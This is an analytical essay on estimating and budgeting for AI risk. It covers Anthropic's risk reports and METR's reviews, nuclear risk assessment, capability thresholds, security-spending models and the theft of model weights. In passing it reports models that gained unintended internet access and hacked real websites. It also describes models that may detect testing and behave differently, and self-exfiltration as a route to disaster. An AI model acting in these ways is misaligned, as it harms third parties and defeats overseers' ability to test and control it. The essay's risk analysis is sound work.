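**Irreversibility.** A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but it can't withdraw published weights. To see what the ability to withdraw a model is worth, suppose the yearly probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and the developer will find out which after a year. The table adds up benefits and expected losses over ten years, without discounting.

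| Decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | –$30.5 billion |
| Sell access now, and withdraw it after a year if the risk is high | $5.5 billion |
| Wait a year, and release only if the risk is low | $8.6 billion |

The first two options have the same expected loss in the first year. The $36 billion difference between them comes entirely from the ability to stop. Waiting is better still, but only if the company can learn what it needs without releasing the model.

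A year without a disaster can't show whether the model is dangerous, because even in the dangerous case 99% of years pass without one. The evidence would have to come from tests, or from smaller incidents that show how the model behaves. A single year's ALE leaves all of this out, although it can matter more than the estimate.

### How well a "low risk" claim holds up

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the form of an expected-loss calculation without the numbers. Its most detailed part concerns misalignment, which Anthropic defines, roughly, as a process inside the model that a well-informed, reasonable person would find clearly objectionable and that could influence what the model does. Anthropic treats the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards would not prevent, and breaks it down, in Mowshowitz's account, like this:

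risk = probability of misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

This resembles an ALE, except that it covers the total harm from a set of models instead of the harm in one year, and Anthropic states the factors in words instead of numbers. Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment that shows up across many kinds of task. If a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic says the resulting harm would be "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

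Readers can turn those words into very different loss estimates. Suppose "very unlikely" means anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means that between 30% and 60% of the harm gets through. The expected loss from a $1 trillion disaster is then anywhere from $30 million to $6 billion. The release in the earlier example would pass at the low estimate and fail at the high one, though both are consistent with Anthropic's claims.

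Anthropic's rating in February was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz reports that the company's arguments alone later led to the same rating, but that it settled on "low" to allow for uncertainty. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the change means that expected harm doubled or rose a hundredfold.

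The evaluation group METR reviewed the evidence for the rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would prevent it. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples it had withheld from the public version.

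Their most damaging point is that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A finding of low risk is informative only if Anthropic would probably have reported a higher risk had there been one. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance the risk is high, and that Anthropic would report "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. A report of "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 16%.

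METR's review was short and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the draft. So the criticism is probably sincere, but METR had no independent evidence on which to base a replacement for Anthropic's estimate.

METR had already reached a similar conclusion about a different risk, that AI could automate research and development and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. Anthropic called this risk very low in February 2026. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that this judgement relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had reached the top of most relevant tests. METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer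 as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered "no", up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence, and that figure would still measure staff opinion rather than the probability of a catastrophe.

METR still agreed that this risk was very low, but it based that judgment on evidence that appeared after the model's release. A company can't use such evidence to decide whether to release the model.

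By November, the capability threshold and the risk estimate gave different results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. But a company relying on the risk estimate alone would have had no reason to respond.

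Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR much more access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't have settled the matter, but other researchers could have debated it.

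Two lapses that came to light in 2026 are relevant to the last factor in Anthropic's formula, the share of harm that safeguards don't prevent. The Next Web reports that filters meant to stop a model from helping to make biological weapons were off for 133 million conversations with contractors over about eleven months. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic didn't notice until the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An estimate of how well a filter works doesn't apply to the months when the filter is off. Any estimate of how often staff catch bad behaviour should also account for how long they took to notice the unintended access and the hacks.

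Mowshowitz also disputes Anthropic's claim that its list of eight routes to disaster, such as a model copying itself out of the company, is sufficient. He argues that dealing with eight foreseen dangers gives little assurance against one that nobody foresaw, particularly if the company designed its defences around those eight. Morse made much the same complaint about FIPS 65 in 1980.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more evidence before anyone talks of auditing. Numerical estimates would make the claims less vague, but without published evidence, an estimate of 1 in 1,000 would be no easier to check than a description of the risk as "low".

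### What nuclear regulators did with their first estimates

People who want numerical estimates of AI risk, including SaferAI, often point to nuclear power. US regulators once argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. By 1966 experts had recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which required estimating its probability.

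In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a study led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysts listed events that could start an accident and multiplied the frequency of each by the probability that the safety systems would then fail. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence causes a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The analysts added up the frequencies of many such sequences and estimated about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years.

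The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they fail together about one time in 900. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis discussed failures with a common cause, among other difficulties. The group supported the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

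In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of WASH-1400's summary, which had compared the danger from reactors with that from meteorites, and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had correctly found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break on which regulators had concentrated, even though its estimate of the total risk was unreliable.

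In 1986 the NRC set a numerical goal that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death. Americans then had about a 5-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million a year. In everyday work, NRC staff use a simpler benchmark of less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC still describes its decisions as "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based". Engineers must provide backup systems and safety margins whatever the calculated probability.

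This history supports using imperfect estimates, but not as a rule for approving individual reactors. More than a decade passed between the first study and the goals, and the reactors barely changed in that time.

AI lacks the features that made the nuclear method work. WASH-1400 had no meltdowns to count, but it could estimate the probability of one from the failure records of pumps, valves and generators. An AI model has no such parts. SaferAI's models divide an attack into stages that play a similar role, but they use experts' guesses in place of failure records. Unlike faulty equipment, attackers can also choose another route when one is blocked.

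The models being assessed also keep changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure. This weakens METR's main reason for accepting Anthropic's rating, which was that the models couldn't yet do much harm. Unlike reactors, models may also recognise when they are being tested, a limitation Anthropic itself lists, so their behaviour in tests may not match their behaviour in use.

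A developer can measure failure rates for some of the AI chain, as nuclear engineers do for their plants. It can count how often testers get past a filter, or how often its monitoring misses bad behaviour that staff have planted. Measuring these rates wouldn't have revealed that the filters were off for the contractors' conversations, but nuclear engineers had the same problem at Three Mile Island, where workers had left valves closed on the backup water supply.

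### Deriving capability thresholds from risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because these concern harm directly, but that developers can evaluate capabilities more reliably. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. Risk estimates should play a more direct role if they become more reliable.

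Suppose society will accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose also that experts judge the chance would exceed this level if criminals had a model that could complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network half the time. To leave a margin, the developer sets its threshold at success in one attempt in five. When a new model is ready, testers run the attack and count how often the model succeeds, without having to estimate the probability of disaster again.

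The company still has to guess, but it now does so when choosing the figure of one in five rather than when deciding whether to release the model. This is an improvement because the company makes the guess before it has a finished product and impatient customers, and outsiders can criticise it in advance. The margin also has to allow for luck. A model that would succeed one time in three, well above the threshold, has about a 10% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts, so ten attempts are too few.

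A capability limit with no connection to risk would be simpler. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which would rise over time, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

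perplexity = e^(–average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and models are less likely to reach the best possible score than on a test with 40 tasks.

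In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The last objection seems the strongest. Two models could predict text equally well even if one had also been trained for months to break into computers. A perplexity limit would treat them alike, even though any sensible estimate of losses would differ between them. Perplexity might still help decide when a model needs closer examination, which is how the Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power.

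Companies can also move their thresholds. Anthropic's August risk report describes changes to its thresholds for automated research and biological weapons since the previous report. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. Critics say version 3 abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show the risk was acceptable. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it.

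A numerical risk limit wouldn't necessarily be firmer. A developer with a limit of 1 in 500 and an estimate of 1 in 400 could meet the limit by revising one of the inputs, for example by assuming that its filters stop a few more attacks. That would be harder to notice than a change in the published rules. Bank supervisors similarly worried about letting banks use scenarios and control assessments to lower their own capital requirements.

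Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators, not companies, should ultimately set the acceptable level of risk. The worked example supports this conclusion. With its own losses capped at $100 billion, the company would have chosen a limit of 1 in 50, and the people exposed to the other $900 billion in losses would have had no say in that choice.

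## Whether loss estimates can set security budgets

A developer has to protect a model from theft whether or not it releases the model. Security budgets still usually follow the FIPS 31 rule of buying a control if it reduces ALE by more than it costs.

This rule applies to one purchase at a time. To set a whole budget, a company has to keep buying until the next dollar would reduce expected loss by less than a dollar. That point depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises.

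### The 37% limit

The best-known model of this is by Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let v be the probability that an attack succeeds under the company's present defences, and let L be the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The expected loss is then vL. Spending a further z dollars lowers the probability of success from v to S(z), so

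net benefit = [v − S(z)] × L − z

Each extra dollar helps less than the one before, and the net benefit is greatest when the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Gordon and Loeb worked out the answer for two families of curves:

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β

S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how well the spending works, and β is at least 1.

The second family is easier to follow. For a given v, each dollar removes the same share of whatever risk remains. If that share is a (which equals −α × ln v), the expected loss after spending z is vL × e^(−az). One more dollar saves a × vL × e^(−az), and setting this equal to 1 gives the best budget:

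z = ln(a × vL) / a

As a share of the expected loss, this is ln(k)/k, where k = a × vL. That share peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when k equals e (about 2.718). In the first family, the highest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, 30% when β is 2, and approaches 1/e as β grows. So in both families the best budget never exceeds 37% of the expected loss.

For a company with an expected loss of $50 million, the limit is $18.4 million. The table uses the second family.

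| Share of remaining risk that each $1 million removes | Best budget | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | $50 million |
| 3% | $13.8 million | $32.8 million |
| 5.3% | $18.4 million | $18.4 million |
| 10% | $15.8 million | $9.5 million |
| 20% | $10.8 million | $4.5 million |
| 50% | $5.1 million | $1.4 million |

The best budget is small when controls hardly work, and also when they work so well that a few million dollars is enough. The 37% limit is therefore a ceiling, although people often treat it as a target. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) describes 37% as the optimal level of investment. Maryland Smith Research (2026), from Gordon and Loeb's university, states the limit correctly but recommends it to executives as a budget benchmark. If the model is right, a company that spends the full 37% will usually spend too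 much.

The second family also implies that the most exposed information may not be worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, extra spending pays only if an attack has between about a 10% and a 70% chance of success. They illustrate this with a firm's plan to sell one of its businesses, where so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. An AI developer's research ideas may be similar. According to a RAND study of how to protect them, these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain than model weights.

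### Where the limit fails

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for every smooth curve with diminishing returns, and it does not. Suppose each $1 million a company spends removes 1/45 of the *original* risk, until $45 million has removed nearly all of it. If the expected loss is $50 million, each million spent saves about $1.1 million, so the company should spend close to $45 million, or 90% of the expected loss.

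The 37% limit holds if each dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The $45 million example does not meet this condition, because the share rises from 2% for the first million to nearly all of it for the last. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* credits Baryshnikov (2012) with proving the limit in full generality, but no proof can cover every curve that Gordon and Loeb allowed.

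Protecting model weights may well not meet the condition. Irregular's summary of a RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, says RAND found 38 distinct ways to attack them. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. If a determined thief can use any route that is still open, closing the first 37 may reduce the risk much less than closing the last one.

Attackers also react to defences, but Gordon and Loeb hold the probability of an attack fixed. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker and finds that a company's best budget may be as large as the entire loss from a breach. In that model, a small change in vulnerability can move the best budget from nothing to "all in", presumably because enough protection makes an attack not worth attempting. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment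 under clustered attacks* (2025) changes a different assumption and lets attacks arrive in bursts.

There seems to be no good empirical test of the 37% limit. A test would need to measure how quickly risk falls as real firms spend more on security. Loss records are a poor measure of this because heavily targeted firms buy more security.

Gordon and Loeb state that their model assumes a company that cares only about its average loss, and that they did not intend it for "national/public assets" or potentially catastrophic losses. This is the model's most important restriction for AI. A company that fears a very large loss should spend more than the model recommends.

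### Ordinary losses and stolen weights

An AI developer can still use the purchasing rule for much of its budget. Suppose criminals with stolen cards and hijacked accounts cost it $12 million a year, and a $2 million tool should prevent a quarter of that. The expected saving is $3 million, so the developer buys the tool. This kind of fraud happens every day, so the developer can check the saving against a few months of records. Short outages are similar. Large thefts of customer data are rarer, so the developer has to use industry figures, which are decent for typical losses but poor for extreme ones.

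The theft of model weights is different because the company has no such records and most of the harm may fall on other people. RAND (2024) cites estimates that the computing used for training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures don't measure the company's loss from a theft, because it keeps its own copy of the weights and instead loses some of its lead over competitors. The thief can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

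RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 people at frontier AI companies, and defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

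RAND warned in 2024 that if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would need far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the leading developers OpenAI and Anthropic were still at or just below level 3, around the middle of the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August risk report had already described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown flaws, as "out of scope" for its safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could stop them.

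AI companies say more about their security hiring than about their security spending. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI and that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve watching its own staff, and told investors that people using false identities keep applying to work there. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where its most advanced AI team works.

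None of these companies appears to have published a security budget. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that what AI companies spend on security doesn't match what they say about the risk. Nobody outside the companies can check this, but if she is right, a shortage of cash is unlikely to be the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would use less than 1% of that cash. The loss of convenience and speed may matter more than the money, since RAND points out that customers need constant online access to the same models the company wants to isolate.

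### A break-even test for one control

A company can sometimes avoid estimating the cost of a theft. Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of theft from 5% to 2%. It prevents an average of 0.03 thefts a year, so it pays for itself if

cost of a theft > $20 million / 0.03 = $667 million

The company only has to judge whether a theft would cost more than $667 million. This makes the test useful when losses have a heavy tail, because people who disagree about whether the average theft would cost $5 billion or $500 billion can still agree to buy the control.

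They also have to agree about the probabilities, however. The table gives the break-even cost of a theft for the same $20 million control.

| Yearly probability of theft without the control | Control prevents 60% of thefts | Control prevents 20% of thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $167 million | $500 million |
| 5% | $667 million | $2 billion |
| 1% | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $33 billion | $100 billion |

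Small uncertainties in both probabilities produce a wide range of break-even costs. If the original probability is between 4% and 6%, and the control lowers it to between 1.5% and 3%, the break-even cost could be anywhere from $444 million to $2 billion. A company's experience won't soon show which estimates are right. With a 5% yearly risk, a company has a 60% chance of having no thefts in a decade, compared with 82% at a 2% risk. A company might also fail to notice a theft, because nothing would be missing.

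The calculation also works in reverse. If the directors are confident that a theft would cost at least $10 billion, the control has to lower the yearly probability of theft by only 0.2 percentage points to justify its cost. Security staff may find it easier to judge whether a control achieves that reduction than to estimate its full effect.

A company that applies the test to each control separately and buys everything that passes can overspend, because each control reduces the risk left for the others to prevent. If three controls each cost $20 million and each stops 60% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed, the first lowers the probability of theft from 5% to 2%, the second to 0.8% and the third to 0.32%. The break-even cost of a theft rises from $667 million for the first control to $1.7 billion for the second and $4.2 billion for the third.

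The result depends most on whose losses are counted. If a theft would cost the company $200 million and everyone else $2 billion, as in an earlier example, the first $20 million control would save the company only $6 million a year but society as a whole $66 million.

### Buying a level or surviving a scenario

Instead of budgeting from loss estimates, a developer could choose which attackers it wants to stop and find the cheapest set of controls that would stop them. Setting a security level this way suits model weights better than buying controls one at a time, because the level covers all the routes to the weights together. Outsiders can also test it by hiring skilled attackers to try to break in. AI companies already promise particular safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, and they could easily include a security level in those promises.

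Level 5 is still more of a goal than a list of specific measures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres. Its references include US government rules for rooms that hold classified material and for equipment whose stray radio signals could leak secrets. These measures would make ordinary research slower and more awkward, so the standard also aims to protect productivity.

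The break-even test can show whether a chosen security level is worth its price. Suppose moving from level 3 to level 5 cost $1 billion a year and cut the yearly probability of theft from 5% to 1%. The move would be worth it if a theft cost more than $25 billion. A company might doubt that its own losses would be so large, but a government worried about attacks on power grids might find that figure plausible.

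In a stress scenario, the company might assume that a foreign state copied its best model three months ago and that staff have just found out. Working through the response is a good way to find gaps in detection and recovery, such as missing records of which files were copied.

However, a stress scenario is a weak guide to spending on prevention. A company with $131 billion in cash could survive almost any direct cost of a theft, so its directors could find the exercise reassuring even if the stolen model did enormous damage elsewhere. For model weights, a required level of security is the better basis for a budget, with the break-even test as a check on its price.

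### How much society should spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers how much society should spend in total to prevent AI from killing everybody. Security would be one part of that spending. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

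In Jones's model, people divide their income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. A single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period of several years. People choose x to get the highest value of

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption now, V is the value of the rest of their lives, β discounts the future and δ(x) is the probability of extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

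δ₀ is the risk without any spending, and φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove. The last term has the same shape as Gordon and Loeb's second family of functions, because each dollar removes a fixed share of the remaining removable risk.

Jones assumes a baseline risk of 1%, with the danger arriving after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. He values a life at $10 million, in line with the figures US agencies use for safety rules, and gives no weight to future generations. With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Average optimal spending was 8.1% of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65% gave at least 1%.

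The 15.8% conflicts with Jones's own value of a life. At $10 million a life, lowering the risk by 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000 per person. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person, four times as much. The cause is probably a mismatch of units in this March 2025 version of the paper. The model compares ten years of spending with the value of a life measured in years of consumption, but subtracts only one year's lost consumption. The last column of the table solves the same equation with every year's lost consumption included.

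| Inputs | Jones's result, share of GDP a year | With every year's lost consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0% |
| 0.5% risk | 8.3% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% risk | – | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | – | 15.8% |

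The corrected results are zero mainly because the model assumes that safety is extremely expensive, so they don't show that society should spend nothing. In the model, removing half of the removable risk takes a year's GDP, about $30 trillion in the United States, and the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the last. If a year's GDP could remove 99% of the removable risk instead of half, the corrected result at a 1% risk would be spending of about 2% of GDP a year. There is no evidence on whether half or 99% is closer to the truth.

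The size of the risk matters just as much. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even in the corrected model, risks that high justify spending 8% to 16% of GDP. Jones may therefore be right that society spends too little, but only if the risk is higher than the baseline or can be reduced more cheaply. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, and that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies this without giving special weight to the distant future.

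### Closing the gap between the two budgets

Jones's social budget includes every life, valued at $10 million each, while a company's budget includes only the company's own losses. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Even a careful estimate of Anthropic's own annual losses would leave out almost all of that harm.

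*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* summarises a later extension of Gordon and Loeb's model, in which counting harm to outsiders raises the best security budget by at most 37% of that expected harm. If a company has a 1% yearly chance of a theft that would cost it $200 million and everyone else $2 billion, the ceiling on its best budget is about $740,000 a year counting only its own losses and about $8.1 million counting everyone's. The gap could be much wider for catastrophic losses, which the model excludes.

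Governments could narrow the gap by making the company pay for harm to others. The $20 million control in the break-even example pays for itself once a theft costs the company $667 million. A company with $200 million of direct losses would buy it if courts also made it pay $467 million, or 23%, of the $2 billion of harm to others. Liability still fails if victims can't trace the harm or the company can't pay, and compulsory insurance would help only with the second problem.

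A subsidy doesn't depend on lawsuits. The control is worth $6 million a year to the company, so a public contribution of $14 million would make it worth buying, and society would still gain $46 million a year. A subsidy is harder to justify, though, because it would pay a company with $131 billion in cash to protect its own product.

Jones raises the possibility of taxing GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, to fund safety research. Such a tax would suit research that benefits every developer, which no single company has much reason to fund. The tax would do little to prevent theft of model weights, because a company would owe the same amount however well it protected them.

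A legal requirement to reach a given security level deals with theft most directly. Neuberger thinks AI companies should have to do more. A requirement would also reduce the disadvantage to a company that isolates its models and slows down its researchers when its rivals don't. It wouldn't bind developers in other countries, and someone would still have to choose the level by weighing uncertain harm against cost. It would need inspectors with access to the companies' systems, or developers could dispute the results as Anthropic disputed RAND's.
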